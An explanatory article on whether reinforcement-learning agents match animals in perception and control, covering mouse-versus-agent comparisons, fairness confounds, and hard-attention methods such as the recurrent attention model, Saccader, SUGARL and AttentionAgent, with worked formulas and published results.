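# Do reinforcement-learning agents acquire perception and control abilities comparable to evolved ones?

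## What does it mean to compare a trained agent with an evolved animal?

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, tries actions and receives a number, the reward, that scores the outcome. It adjusts its behaviour to obtain more reward, without being shown the right answer. Researchers have used RL to train neural networks that play video games from the screen image, steer simulated animal bodies and make two-legged robots play football. Natural selection gave animals the ability to see, walk, forage and escape, either directly or by shaping how they learn. Whether RL and natural selection lead to comparable skill depends a good deal on what "comparable" means, which can be at least five different things.

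### How an agent learns from reward

*Mouse vs. AI* (Schneider, Canzano and colleagues, 2025) presents a task in a virtual world that both mice and RL agents can enter. A mouse sees a small grey object across a patch of grass and has to walk to it for a drop of water. The study's numbers give concrete examples of the basic terms.

The *observation* is what the agent receives at one moment, here a greyscale image of 86 by 155 pixels from the agent's own viewpoint. The *action* is its response, given as three numbers for forward or backward movement, sideways movement, and rotation. The environment carries out the action and returns a new image and a *reward*, which is +20 if the agent has reached the target and −1 otherwise. The *policy* is the rule that turns observations into actions. In modern work it is a neural network, and $\pi(a \mid o)$ is the probability that it picks action *a* on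 receiving observation *o*. Some randomness in the policy is useful because it lets the agent discover other actions that work.

The agent's aim is not the next reward but the *return*, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less:

$$R_t = \sum_{t' \ge t} \gamma^{\,t'-t}\, r_{t'}$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, which lies between 0 and 1, reduces the value of later rewards. Without it, an agent that reaches a prize of 20 on its tenth step, after nine penalties of −1, collects 11 points, while an agent that arrives on its fifteenth step collects 6. The penalty therefore favors faster agents, even though the program has no explicit rule about speed. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a prize of 20 that lies nine steps ahead is worth about 7.7 now. Jensen (2023), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*, gives three readings of this factor: the agent may value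 near rewards more, there may be a fixed chance at every step that the episode ends, or discounting may only be a device that makes learning less noisy. The last reading fits practice best, since researchers usually evaluate a finished agent without a discount.

Learning means changing the network's weights, $\theta$, so that the expected return rises. One widely used family of methods, policy gradients, does it roughly like this, averaged over many trials:

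$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \sum_t (R_t - V_t)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t)$$

Here $V_t$ is an estimate of the return the agent could expect at that point, $\alpha$ sets the size of the change, and the gradient term is the direction in weight space that makes the chosen action more likely. If the agent turned left on its third step and then arrived sooner than expected, the bracket is positive, and left turns become more probable for images like the one it saw at that step. If it arrived later than expected, they become less probable. Jiao, Ling and colleagues (2024) explain in *Deep Dive into Model-free Reinforcement Learning for Biological and Robotic Systems* that the update requires only the ability to run more trials, not a model of how the world works.

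An agent can rarely determine the state of the world from one image. If it has turned away from the target, it sees the same plain grass whether the target is behind it to the left or to the right, but the right action differs. This is called *partial observability*, and Jiao and colleagues say it applies to almost all real-life control problems. An agent that retains a trace of the earlier image can use it to turn back the right way. They use a maze to show how much it matters what the designer lets the agent observe. With a complete map the agent can plan a route, with no observations it has to rely on memorised movements, and with a partial view it has to combine what it sees with a record of where it has been.

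### Selection across generations, learning within a lifetime

The mouse's skill comes from both evolution and learning. Over many generations, mice whose inherited traits helped them survive and breed left more descendants. Learning, unlike evolution, corrects the individual animal. The mice in the virtual meadow needed about 13 training sessions to become experts.

The mechanics of RL training look much more like the second process. RL follows a single learner and assigns credit to particular actions in particular situations, whereas a search modelled on natural selection treats the policy as a unit. *Evolutionary Algorithms*, a chapter of an artificial-intelligence textbook, points out that such a search removes a bad choice in one state only indirectly, by eliminating policies that contain it, whereas RL can improve parts of a policy after every action. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto,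 who wrote the standard textbook on RL, make the same criticism in a passage reproduced in *Framework for Learning and Control in the Classical and Quantum Domains* (2023): evolutionary methods "do not notice which states an individual passes through during its lifetime". Some physiological evidence also supports the parallel with learning. Jensen reviews recordings in which dopamine neurons fire in proportion to the gap between expected and received reward, a quantity closely related to the bracketed term in the formula above, though he adds that the simple version of this account has been challenged.

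The resemblance has limits. A typical RL agent starts from random weights and has no ancestors, so training alone must produce what selection and learning produce together in the mouse (how much selection contributes in advance is disputed). Training is also slow. *Psychlab* (2018), a set of psychology experiments for RL agents, likens it to the gradual formation of habits or sharpening of perception, not to the quick learning by which a person picks up a new laboratory task in under an hour. Some agents can also learn quickly. Jensen describes networks that train slowly on many related tasks and can then, with their weights frozen, adapt to a new task of the same kind through their internal activity alone. The model that Jensen reviews places both stages inside one brain, rather than treating the slow stage as evolution and the fast stage as a lifetime.

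Trained agents and evolved animals also get their rewards from different sources. An engineer chose the agent's +20, but no one chose the mouse's thirst or its readiness to run for water. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, trace an animal's rewards back to selection and warn against treating fitness itself as another reward. On their account, selection applies a minimal criterion, survival to reproductive age, and provides no error signal to direct a lineage's improvement. An animal that meets this criterion has satisfied many demands at once, though nothing optimised them individually. If they are right, it is imprecise to describe evolution as just RL on a longer timescale. They also take seriously the idea, which they concede is hypothetical, that patterns of brain activity compete and replicate within a single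 life, which would make learning itself resemble evolution.

### Five measures

*Task success* is the share of attempts that reach the goal, such as getting to a target within five seconds. It needs to be compared with what chance alone would achieve, so *The Animal-AI Environment* (2023), a virtual laboratory for tests in the style of animal psychology, includes agents that act at random.

*Robustness* is how well the success rate holds up when conditions differ from those of training, for example in fog. An average over conditions can hide a sharp drop in one of them, so Schneider and colleagues give equal weight to the average success rate and the lowest one.

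*Experience needed* is the amount of practice a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. Researchers can count it in trials, time steps or hours, and the choice can change the result of the comparison.

*Strategy* is how the system gets to the goal: the route, the cues it relies on, the risks it takes, the mistakes it makes.

An *internal representation* is the activity inside an agent or animal between seeing an image and acting on it. To compare a trained network's representation with a mouse's, researchers freeze the network, feed it the video that the mouse saw, and fit a linear formula that predicts each recorded neuron's activity from the activity of the network's units. The correlation between predicted and measured activity is the network's *neural alignment*.

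An invented case shows how much the results of these comparisons can differ. In a sunny meadow where every object casts a shadow, a mouse and an agent each reach a target object in 80 trials out of 100. The mouse needed 3,000 practice trials to learn this and the agent 3 million. The mouse recognizes the object by its outline, while the agent has learned to head for the darkest patch of ground. Without shadows, the mouse still succeeds in 75 trials out of 100, but the agent succeeds in only 20. Their paths would have revealed the difference even before the shadows were removed, because the agent swerves towards every bush with a deep shadow and the mouse doesn't. The agent's units would also be poor predictors of the mouse's neurons that respond to shape, since the agent never needed shape to earn rewards.

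An observer who had only the two scores of 80 would call the systems equal. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) cites a warning by the roboticist Rodney Brooks that people infer competence from performance in this way, which is fairly reliable when they judge other people but unreliable when they judge machines.

Real results also differ depending on what is compared. In *Navigating Simply, Aligning Deeply*, Pham and Dao (2026) describe how their team won both halves of a competition on the mouse task, using a light two-layer network for robustness and a network with 16 convolutional layers for neural alignment. A single network might still do well on both, but these results are reason enough not to treat one score as a proxy for the other. In *Of Mice and Machines*, Han, Espinosa and colleagues (2025) compared the strategies of mice and agents in a maze with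 a predator. They found that the agents risked "death" for small gains in efficiency, while the mice were cautious.

### What distorts the comparison

Whether the agent beats the mouse or loses to it, researchers need to check several more mundane explanations before crediting the result to learning or evolution.

The first difference to consider is in the sensors. The mice in the virtual meadow ran inside an arc of three screens, each with 600 by 1,024 pixels, that covered 200 degrees of their visual field, while the agent received one small frame. Mouse eyesight is poor, and Schneider and colleagues estimate that even video at the agent's resolution is about 2.4 times finer than a mouse can resolve, so the breadth of the view is a more serious mismatch than its sharpness. A similar mismatch arose with AlphaStar, DeepMind's agent for the strategy game StarCraft II, which beat two professional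 players while it could observe the whole map at once, apart from the areas that the game hides from every player. The developers then made it move a camera as a human must, and it lost a live match to one of the same players. A single match is weak evidence, but Canaan and colleagues rightly treat the change as an attempt to remove an unfair advantage. Researchers can also restrict the better-equipped side. Guimaraes (2025) narrowed the field of view of people and AI agents in a virtual maze to imitate a mouse that feels its way through the dark, although a narrow view only approximates touch.

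The agent and the mouse have different bodies, even though their task is nominally the same. The agent's three numbers become movement directly. The mouse ran with its head clamped in place on a styrofoam ball floating on air. Sensors translated the ball's rotation into steps and turns, using settings that the experimenters had adjusted until the animals did well. The mouse could not move its head to look around, as it ordinarily would. The agent has no limbs to coordinate, so this task does not measure the control of a body.

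It is easy to overlook that animals respond to delayed sensory information, while many simulated agents respond to the current frame. When the experimenters matched brain activity to images, they paired it with the frame from 60 milliseconds earlier to allow for the time signals take to reach the visual cortex. Any muscle movement comes later still. Delay also changes what is worth learning. Jiao and colleagues note that a simulated animal with too short a reaction time might learn to dodge predators at close range, when a slower one would have to read faint cues from far away and avoid the encounter. *Psychlab* measures reaction time in game steps, which can be compared with an animal's milliseconds only after someone decides how long a step lasts.

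Loss of motivation puts animals at a disadvantage in these comparisons. The experimenters restricted the mice's water until they weighed 85 per cent of their normal weight, but the mice still drank their fill and slowed down after 150 to 300 trials. An agent does not slow down in this way, even after a million trials. *Encoding priors in the brain* (2021), which models mice on a simple visual decision, states that an RL agent would far outperform the animals unless the modeller added realistic internal states. When an expert mouse fails three trials in ten, it may have failed to see the target, or it may not have been thirsty enough to try.

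The rewards differ too. A successful mouse got 5 to 15 microlitres of water, and a failed trial led only to a quarter-second tone. Under the published formula, the agent loses a point on every step until it arrives. If its paths turn out straighter than the mouse's, the difference in rewards may explain that without any difference in perception.

Prior experience is the hardest factor to equalise. The mice were between 18 and 50 weeks old, so they had months of experience seeing and walking before the first session, in addition to whatever structure they were born with. They also learned in stages, first receiving water at random intervals with no target, then working with a target straight ahead, and only then with targets off to one side. The baseline agents began from scratch. A count of only the experimental trials understates the experience the mice drew on, while a count that covers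 their whole lives includes much that is irrelevant to finding grey objects in grass.

Canaan and colleagues considered a similar list of dimensions for contests between people and game-playing programs, adding computing power, access to recorded knowledge and common sense. They concluded that complete fairness would require an artificial system essentially equivalent to a human. By the same reasoning, a perfectly fair comparison with a mouse would require another mouse. They don't infer that comparisons are worthless, and there is little reason to, because each dimension matters more for some claims than for others.

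A fair test of a claim about perception would give the agent and the animal the same information at each moment, limited to what the weaker sensor can detect, and the same few movements with the same delay. It would penalize time and failure equally for both, and score the animal only while it is still working for the reward. Altered conditions, such as fog or darkness, should be new to both. Where matching is impractical, the experimenter can instead vary the suspect factor in the agent, for example by blurring its image or slowing its responses, and check whether the result holds. These precautions aren't enough for a claim about speed of learning, because no experimenter can give an agent a mouse's past. The best an experimenter can do is state what each learner had been through before measurement began.

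## How can an agent learn where to look?

The human eye sees fine detail in only a small part of its field of view. *Vision encoders should be image size agnostic and task driven* (2025) puts this region at one or two degrees around the direction of gaze, about the width of a thumb at arm's length. It corresponds to the *fovea*, a patch of the retina densely packed with light receptors. Resolution drops quickly outside it, so people gather detail through rapid eye movements called *saccades*, using the blurred periphery to help judge where to look next. Ognibene and Baldassare (2015), in *Ecological Active Vision*, regard the small, movable fovea as an evolved solution to excess information, since a full visual scene can easily contain more than a primate's brain can process.

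*Hard attention* puts a neural network under a similar constraint. At each step the network receives only a small patch of the scene, called a *glimpse*, so the agent has to pick a location before it sees what is there. This saves computation, but it also turns vision into a control problem, because a badly chosen glimpse gives the agent little information for choosing the next one.

*Soft attention*, the kind that most language models use, receives the whole input and gives each part a weight. If $x_i$ stands for the features of part *i* of an image and $a_i$ for its weight, the next layer typically receives the sum

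$$\sum_i a_i x_i$$

*Gaze on the Prize* (2025) describes a fovea-like mechanism for RL agents that rescales the features of an image using a bell-shaped weighting with a movable centre and an adjustable spread. But the network has already processed the entire image before this step, so the agent doesn't have to find anything. Even a part with a weight of 0.01 still contributes to the result. Elsayed, Kornblith and Le (2019), in *Saccader*, warn that a network's decision may rest on such low-weighted features, which makes the weights an unreliable guide to what the network used.

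### The recurrent attention model

*Recurrent Models of Visual Attention* (Mnih, Heess and colleagues, 2014) presented a network that processes an image through a sequence of glimpses. One of its tasks was to classify a handwritten digit somewhere in a 60-by-60-pixel image, among scattered fragments of other digits.

The *glimpse sensor* cuts out three square patches around the current location, 12, 24 and 48 pixels wide, and shrinks the larger two to 12 by 12, so only the smallest keeps its full detail. Together the patches then contain 432 pixels, compared with 3,600 in the whole image. The widest patch can cover almost two thirds of the image's area, which gives the model blurry peripheral vision.

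A *glimpse network* then combines the patches with the coordinates of the location. It needs both because a short horizontal stroke could be the top of a 7 or the bottom of a 2. Different things look alike through a small window, which Ognibene and Baldassare call the aliasing problem of a limited fovea.

The *recurrent memory*, $h_t$, is a list of 256 numbers that the network recalculates from the previous list and the new glimpse. These numbers hold everything the model retains from earlier glimpses.

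The model has two outputs, and both depend on the memory. The *location output* gives the centre of a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) over the image, and the program draws the next location at random from that curve. The *action output* gives the answer. For images, the model answers after the last glimpse by giving a probability for each digit, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

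These are the error rates for the version with the most glimpses on each task, which was seven for the centred digits and eight for the others:

| Task | Learned glimpses | Convolutional network | Random glimpses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centred digits, 28 × 28 pixels | 1.07% | 1.21% | not reported |
| Shifted digits, 60 × 60 | 1.2% | 1.62% | not reported |
| Shifted digits with clutter, 60 × 60 | 4.04% | 8.09% | 14.4% |
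| Shifted digits with clutter, 100 × 100 | 8.11% | 14.35% | 28.4% |

The last column is the most informative because it isolates the effect of choosing where to look. A model that looked in eight random places made far more mistakes than one of the same design that looked in four places it had learned to choose, which misclassified 4.96 per cent of the smaller cluttered images. Mnih and colleagues attribute the glimpse model's advantage over the convolutional network to its ability to avoid looking at clutter, whereas the convolutional network processes the whole image. That seems plausible, because the gap was much narrower without clutter. But the convolutional network was tiny, with a single convolutional layer followed by one fully connected layer, so the result gives no reason to expect glimpses to beat a modern vision network.

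Mnih and colleagues also tried the model on a game where it had to act as well as look. A one-pixel ball falls down a screen of 24 by 24 pixels, bouncing off the sides, and the agent slides a two-pixel paddle along the bottom to catch it. The agent sees sharply only within a square of 6 by 6 pixels, so it has to look at the ball to locate it exactly. It gets a reward of 1 for a catch and 0 for a miss. After 20 million frames of training, the best agent caught roughly 85 per cent of the balls. A paddle that never moved would catch about one in twelve if the balls landed evenly along the bottom. A video of this agent shows its gaze following the ball near the bottom of the screen.

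The agent learned to track the ball because tracking led to catches, though it was never rewarded for tracking itself. This suggests that rewarding the outcome can be enough to teach a useful eye movement. The evidence is modest because it comes from the best run in a search over training settings, and the game has only one moving object apart from the paddle.

### Why backpropagation cannot train the choice

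Backpropagation, the usual way to train a neural network, works backwards from an error to calculate how a small change in each weight would alter it. This requires every step between the weights and the error to respond smoothly to small changes. In the glimpse model, the weights determine the glimpse's location, the location determines which pixels it contains, and those pixels determine the answer.

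A sensor that cuts along whole pixels has no usable derivative with respect to location. Moving the location by a tenth of a pixel usually returns exactly the same patch, so the derivative is zero, and crossing a pixel boundary changes the patch abruptly. A sensor that blended neighbouring pixels would have a usable derivative, but only a local one. When the digit is 20 pixels to the left and outside the glimpse, the pixels inside the glimpse carry no information about how much looking left would help.

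Soft attention avoids this because the network already has every part of the image. The derivative of the weighted sum with respect to $a_i$ is $x_i$, so the network can calculate what would happen if it paid more attention to part *i*, whereas under hard attention it would have to look there to find out.

Mnih and colleagues therefore trained the location output by trial and error, using a rule called REINFORCE that they credit to Ronald Williams (1992). It is a policy gradient, like the general formula for learning from reward, with a location in place of a movement. If the model makes *M* attempts and takes *T* glimpses in each, the estimate of the gradient is

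$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(l_t^i \mid h_t^i)\,(R^i - b_t^i)$$

Here $J$ is the expected reward, $l_t^i$ the location the program drew, $R^i$ the reward for the attempt and $b_t^i$ the *baseline*, an estimate of the reward regardless of the location drawn. The formula requires the derivative of the log-probability of that location, which depends only on the network's bell curve, so no derivative of the image is needed.

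The training images came with correct labels, so Mnih and colleagues used ordinary backpropagation to train the answer output, the memory and the glimpse network. Only the location output always depended on REINFORCE.

### A worked example

Take the horizontal coordinate alone, with −1 at the left edge of the image, 0 at the centre and 1 at the right edge. Suppose that the network outputs a mean of $\mu = 0.2$, the standard deviation is fixed at $\sigma = 0.2$, and the program draws the location $l = 0.5$. In an image 60 pixels wide, the model has looked 15 pixels to the right of the centre when its average look would have been 6 pixels to the right. For a Gaussian, the derivative of the log-probability with respect to the mean is

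$$\frac{\partial \log \pi(l)}{\partial \mu} = \frac{l-\mu}{\sigma^2} = \frac{0.5-0.2}{0.04} = 7.5$$

Suppose the baseline is 0.6, a predicted success rate of six in ten. If the model names the digit correctly, the reward is 1 and the gradient is 7.5 × (1 − 0.6) = +3.0. If it gets the digit wrong, the reward is 0 and the gradient is 7.5 × (0 − 0.6) = −4.5. With a learning rate of 0.01, a correct answer moves the mean to 0.23, towards the place where the model looked, and a wrong answer moves it to 0.155, away from that place. Backpropagation then carries this change into the weights that produced the mean.

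The same glimpse can be followed by a right or a wrong answer, because the answer also depends on the other glimpses and on how well the rest of the network can read digits at this stage of training. The formula can't separate these influences. When the model takes six glimpses, a look at an empty corner gets credit for a correct answer that the other five made possible, and a good look is penalized when the classifier mistakes a 4 for a 9.

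The individual gradients are noisy even when a glimpse is useful. Suppose that looking at 0.5 raises the chance of a correct answer from 60 to 70 per cent. The average gradient is then 0.7 × 3.0 − 0.3 × 4.5 = +0.75, which points in the right direction. But each individual gradient is either +3.0 or −4.5, and their standard deviation is about 3.4, more than four times the average. The model would need to look at that spot about 84 times before the average was two standard errors above zero. This estimate covers only one coordinate of one glimpse, with everything else held fixed.

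The baseline reduces some of the noise. Random draws fall evenly on both sides of the mean, so subtracting a fixed number from the reward doesn't change the average gradient, but it can reduce the variance of the estimate. If every location gave the same 60 per cent chance of success, the correct update would be zero, and a baseline of 0.6 would cut the variance from 15 to 6.

The width of the bell curve matters too. Halving the standard deviation to 0.1 would typically double the size of the updates, but the model would explore only half as far from the curve's center. A very wide curve would scatter the glimpses. Mnih and colleagues chose the width by random search. They also tried a fixed set of locations instead, but found it difficult to learn a policy over more than 25.

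### The fovea controller of 1990

The idea of training a network to move an artificial fovea is much older than the 2014 model. *Learning Algorithms for Networks with Internal and External Feedback* (Schmidhuber, 1990) describes a controller that searched a scene of 512 by 512 pixels using a movable retina with about 40 inputs, sharp in the centre and coarse at the edge. An object could appear anywhere in the scene and at any angle, and the controller had to shift and rotate the retina until a particular detail of the object was in view, which usually took about 30 steps. No teacher specified the movements, so the controller learned only from the difference between its final input and the desired one.

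Schmidhuber got around the missing derivative by training a second network to predict what the retina would receive after each movement. In his words, this network served to "make the world differentiable". Backpropagation could then carry the final error back through the predictor and then the controller at each step, all the way to the start of the search.

The predictor couldn't predict exactly what a movement would reveal, because objects appeared in the scene at random. Schmidhuber argued that the controller would still improve as long as the approximate gradient tended to point in roughly the same direction as the true one. In his experiments the controller learned correct sequences of movements even though the predictor was often wrong, and it could follow a moving target that was no faster than the retina. He reports these results in words, without success rates.

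Whether this counts as RL depends on the definition. Schmidhuber (2018) calls the system a reinforcement-learning controller in *One Big Net For Everything*, and it did have to discover its own movements. But the difference between two sets of inputs contains much more information than a reward of 0 or 1, and the method was not REINFORCE. According to Elsayed and colleagues, Butko and Movellan introduced policy gradients to the field in 2008, and Mnih and colleagues were among those who extended them to neural-network policies.

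### Making the signal less sparse

Policy gradients worked on small images of digits, but photographs were much harder. ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, has 1,000 categories, so a network that guesses at random is right once in a thousand attempts. Almost all its rewards are therefore 0, wherever it looks. Ognibene and Baldassare describe a related problem in robots that learn to handle objects. A robot must look in the right places to guide its hand, but it can learn where to look only from the feedback that successful hand movements produce.

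*Saccader* avoids this circular problem by pretraining the network to find reasonable places to look before trial and error begins. Elsayed and colleagues first trained a network to classify patches of 77 by 77 pixels at 361 overlapping positions in each photograph. They next trained a location network to rank these positions by how strongly each patch indicated some category. They then applied REINFORCE, with six glimpses and a reward of 1 for a correct answer. No step required a person to mark the important parts of an image. Removing the location pretraining lowered accuracy, and Elsayed and colleagues conclude that the model needs it.

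The best version of *Saccader* classified 75 per cent of the photographs correctly while its classifier processed 29 per cent of the image area. Trial and error seems to have improved on the pretraining, because a policy that took the highest-scoring patches did worse. That policy repeatedly chose neighbouring views of the same feature, while the trained policy spread its glimpses over different features. A separate classifier also lost more accuracy when Elsayed and colleagues blacked out the patches *Saccader* chose than when they blacked out patches chosen by other methods.

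*Saccader* has a large flaw as a model of an eye. It selects patches using features computed from the whole image at full resolution, whereas an animal's wide view is blurred. Only its classifier is restricted to the selected patches. Using a wide view to choose locations is not unnatural in itself. *A dual foveal-peripheral visual processing model implements efficient saccade selection* (Daucé, Albiges and Perrinet, 2020) also does this, with separate pathways for what an object is and where to look, following a division in the anatomy of the brain.

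Hard attention also did not make *Saccader* as stable as human sight. Some researchers had suggested that foveal vision might explain why small, deliberate changes to an image mislead neural networks but not people. Elsayed and colleagues altered a sample of photographs in this way, with changes too small for a person to notice, and the basic model's accuracy fell from 70.1 per cent to 0.2 per cent.

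A different remedy is to reward each look for the information it brings. In the system that Sahni and Isbell (2021), in *Hard Attention Control by Mutual Information Maximization*, propose, an agent keeps an internal map of its surroundings and uses it to predict the entire scene, including the parts that it can't currently see. It then places a small window somewhere and compares the prediction with what is there. The reward for the look is the size of the mistake:

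$$r_t = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i \in I_t} (s_t^i - \tau_t^i)^2$$

where $s_t^i$ is the true value of pixel *i*, $\tau_t^i$ the predicted value and $I_t$ the set of pixels inside the window. It may seem odd to reward mistakes. But the agent updates its map with whatever it sees, so a look at the place where the map is most wrong does the most to correct it. The agent receives this reward after every look, without waiting for the end of a task, and the credit goes to the look that earned it.

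The theoretical aim is to maximise the *mutual information* between the location and the next state of the scene, which is how much the choice of location reduces uncertainty about that state. Sahni and Isbell acknowledge that their final formula only approximates this quantity. It drops a term that the agent can't calculate from a single look and adds a small bonus for varied choices. They found that it worked better than a closer approximation.

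In a simple grid world, as the agent's map improved, it shifted its attention from mostly the walls to its own marker, whose movements were harder to predict, and eventually to moving enemies. Each kind of object stopped being rewarding once the agent could predict it. An agent that seeks surprise may therefore keep staring at random static, which never becomes predictable, a well-known failure called the "noisy TV" problem. Surprising things are also not necessarily useful for the task, although in one of Sahni and Isbell's two test environments, the map built by seeking surprise supported better control than glimpses trained on the task's own reward.

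REINFORCE is still in use. *Why We Look Where We Look* (2026) uses it to train the eye movements of a vision-language model with an artificial fovea, one fixation at a time. The method smooths the gradient across the image, so that a successful look at one patch also makes the model more likely to look at nearby patches. The paper reports that this makes learning more stable. Smoothing assumes that neighbouring locations are about equally useful, which is often true of photographs.

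An agent can also learn where to look without gradients. Schmidhuber lists artificial evolution beside policy gradients as a way to train networks when no teacher can supply the right actions. A program makes many slightly altered copies of a network's weights, lets each copy attempt the task, and builds the next generation from the copies that scored best. The program never calculates a derivative, so this method works even though the choice of location is abrupt. AttentionAgent, a game-playing system that passes only a few patches of the screen to its controller, was trained this way.

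Chance can still mislead an evolutionary search. If an altered copy names 70 out of 100 digits correctly and its parent names 60, the difference is only about one and a half standard errors, so the copy may just have been lucky. A large network can also be altered in an enormous number of ways. Schmidhuber notes that evolving a compact description of the weights, rather than the weights themselves, can often shrink the search dramatically.

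## Do agents with a limited view learn to use it well?

An agent that has to act as well as look has a harder task than the digit classifiers, which get eight glimpses of a digit that doesn't move. In a game, the agent usually gets one glimpse before it has to act. The ball keeps moving while the agent looks elsewhere, and the agent's own moves change what there is to see.

Comparing the agent with one that takes random glimpses is useful here too, as is comparing it with one whose view is fixed on a single spot. A comparison with an agent that sees the whole scene shows how much the small view reduces performance. A good result on one comparison doesn't rule out a poor result on another.

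### Small windows in simple games

Sahni and Isbell tested their surprise-seeking gaze in PhysEnv, a simulated world where the agent must reach a goal while avoiding moving enemies. The agent saw a window of 21 by 21 pixels in a scene of 84 by 84, or 6.25 per cent of the scene at a time. They first trained the gaze and the internal map, without any task reward, on 500,000 steps of another agent's recorded play. Then they froze both and trained a separate policy to move around using the map.

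An agent with a full view did best, and the surprise-seeking agent came second. An agent whose gaze was trained on the task's reward did poorly. An agent whose window stayed on its own marker failed to learn at all, probably because it rarely saw the goal or the enemies. But in a simpler grid world, every way of moving the window led to similar results, even when the map was poor. Sahni and Isbell suggest that an accurate map was unnecessary there because the area was small and the enemies moved in simple ways.

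In PhysEnv, the gaze trained on task reward produced a less accurate map than random looking. The average error per pixel was 0.083 for the task-reward gaze, 0.061 for random looking and 0.052 for the surprise-seeking gaze. Sahni and Isbell left random looking out of their control comparison in PhysEnv, so it is hard to tell how much of their agent's advantage came from seeking surprise and how much from just covering the scene.

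Querido, Sardinha and Melo (2023), in *Learning to Perceive in Deep Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, adapted the recurrent attention model to video games. They trained it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can change the policy. In the Atari games Pong and Space Invaders, the best glimpse had three square patches, 40, 80 and 160 pixels wide, and the sensor shrank the larger two to 40 by 40. The agent thus processed 4,800 pixels per step, compared with 33,600 in the full frame. In CarRacing, a driving game with a smaller screen, the best glimpse had two patches, 40 and 80 pixels wide. These are the average scores over three training runs:

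| Game | Learned glimpses | Random glimpses | Full view, one frame plus memory | Full view, last four frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong (maximum 21) | 19.8 | −20.2 | 19.9 | 20.8 |
| Space Invaders | 544 | 467 | 813 | 2,222 |
| CarRacing | 641 | 590 | 660 | 824 |

Querido and colleagues stress that the glimpse agent roughly matched a full-view agent in Pong and CarRacing. Both agents received one frame at a time and had to remember earlier ones. A standard PPO agent, which receives the last four frames together and so can see speed and direction directly, scored four times as much as the glimpse agent in Space Invaders and clearly more in CarRacing. The smaller view therefore made little difference to the score in two games when agents of similar design were compared, though that design wasn't strong.

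The agent's view was also less restricted than one would expect from the pixel count. An Atari screen is 160 pixels wide and 210 high, so the widest patch always spans the full width and covers 76 per cent of the area. The program keeps every patch inside the frame, so the widest one can move only 50 pixels vertically and not at all sideways. The agent therefore has a blurred picture of most of the game wherever it looks. This probably helps explain why random glimpses did nearly as well as learned ones in Space Invaders and CarRacing, where the differences in score are smaller than the standard deviation of the glimpse agent's own runs.

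In Pong, by contrast, the agent with random glimpses lost almost every point. Yet the successful agent kept its gaze near the middle of the screen and located the paddles with its blurred outer patches. Both results may arise because the part of the network that moves the paddle receives the contents of the glimpse but not its coordinates. Unless the gaze holds still, a ball halfway up the glimpse could be at various heights on the screen, and the agent needs to know the ball's height because the paddles move up and down. In Space Invaders, the player's cannon moves sideways, so horizontal position matters instead, and the widest patch never shifts horizontally. The Pong agent may therefore have learned mainly to keep its gaze steady. Fixing the gaze at the centre would have tested this, but Querido and colleagues did not try it.

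### Separate policies for looking and acting

Shang and Ryoo (2023), in *Active Vision Reinforcement Learning under Limited Visual Observability*, compared their agent with fixed views. Their method, SUGARL, trains a motor policy that plays the game and a sensory policy that places the view. Both policies share one visual network. They tested it in 26 Atari games with a square view 20, 30 or 50 pixels wide, which covered about 6, 13 or 35 per cent of the 84-by-84-pixel screen. The sensory policy chose among 16 positions on a four-by-four grid. A short memory combined recent views, placing each where it had appeared on the screen.

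SUGARL adds a second reward to the game's own score:

$$r_t = -\bigl(1 - p(a_t \mid o_t, o_{t+1})\bigr)$$

A separate network receives two successive views, $o_t$ and $o_{t+1}$, and predicts which motor action the agent took between them. The penalty is $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives to the correct action, $a_t$. Suppose the agent steps left in a boxing game. If its boxer appears in both views, the network might give the correct action a probability of 0.9, for a penalty of 0.1. If the views show only an empty corner of the ring, they contain no sign of the step, so the probability might fall to 0.1 and the penalty rise to 0.9.

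SUGARL rewards the agent for watching the effects of its own actions, which is almost the reverse of Sahni and Isbell's reward for surprise. SUGARL's rule gives no reward for watching an enemy that moves independently of the agent, however dangerous the enemy is. Shang and Ryoo acknowledge that the reward covers only predictions about the agent itself.

Scores are relative to that of a full-view agent trained for the same million steps, which counts as 1. With the 50-pixel view and nothing visible outside it, SUGARL scored 0.81, while random views scored 0.37. SUGARL without the extra reward scored only 0.42, so, as in PhysEnv, the task's reward alone taught the agent rather little about where to look.

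SUGARL also beat views fixed at the centre, the upper left and the bottom right. This is better evidence that the agent learned to look in useful places than its win over random views, because an agent might beat random views just by keeping its view steady. The margin over the centre and the bottom right was small with the 50-pixel view, since those places usually contain the most valuable information in Atari games. The margin grew as the view shrank and the agent could no longer see enough from one spot.

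When Shang and Ryoo added a blurred image of the rest of the screen, SUGARL's score overtook the full-view agent's by 0.01 to 0.2, depending on the size of the view. With the 50-pixel view, it won 13 of the 26 games. But this was early in training. After five million steps, the full-view agent's score had risen to 4.1, and SUGARL without the blurred surroundings was still improving, but more slowly. A chosen view may help an agent get started by removing clutter, but these results don't show that it beats a full view in the long run.

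SUGARL also controlled a movable camera in simulations of a robot arm. Its best version scored 291 at opening a door and 74 at wiping a table, against 241 and 49 for the best of four hand-chosen camera positions. That version scored only 65 at fitting a nut, though another version narrowly beat the hand-chosen positions, 109 to 103. A camera mounted on the robot's hand did far better than SUGARL at lifting a block (234, against at most 107 for any version) and at stacking blocks. A hand-mounted camera already points at whatever the hand approaches, so learning where to look adds less.

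### Ten patches out of 529

*Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents* (Tang, Nguyen and Ha, 2020) uses evolutionary search to train AttentionAgent, which restricts its input at a later stage. The agent receives the whole image and divides it into 529 overlapping patches of 7 by 7 pixels. Each patch splits one vote among all the patches, and the program keeps the ten with the most votes. The controller receives only the coordinates of those ten patches, not their contents. The coordinates still provide some information about what is there, because the voting tends to pick the same kinds of things, such as the markings on a bend.

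The whole system has 3,667 adjustable weights, few enough for a search that tries 256 altered copies in each generation. It scored 914 in CarRacing, where 900 counts as solving the game, while a full-view PPO agent scored 865. In a shooting game where the player dodges fireballs, the limited-view system survived for 1,125 steps on average, compared with 1,092 for a full-view system built on a learned world model. Both averages have standard deviations above 500, so the difference is not meaningful.

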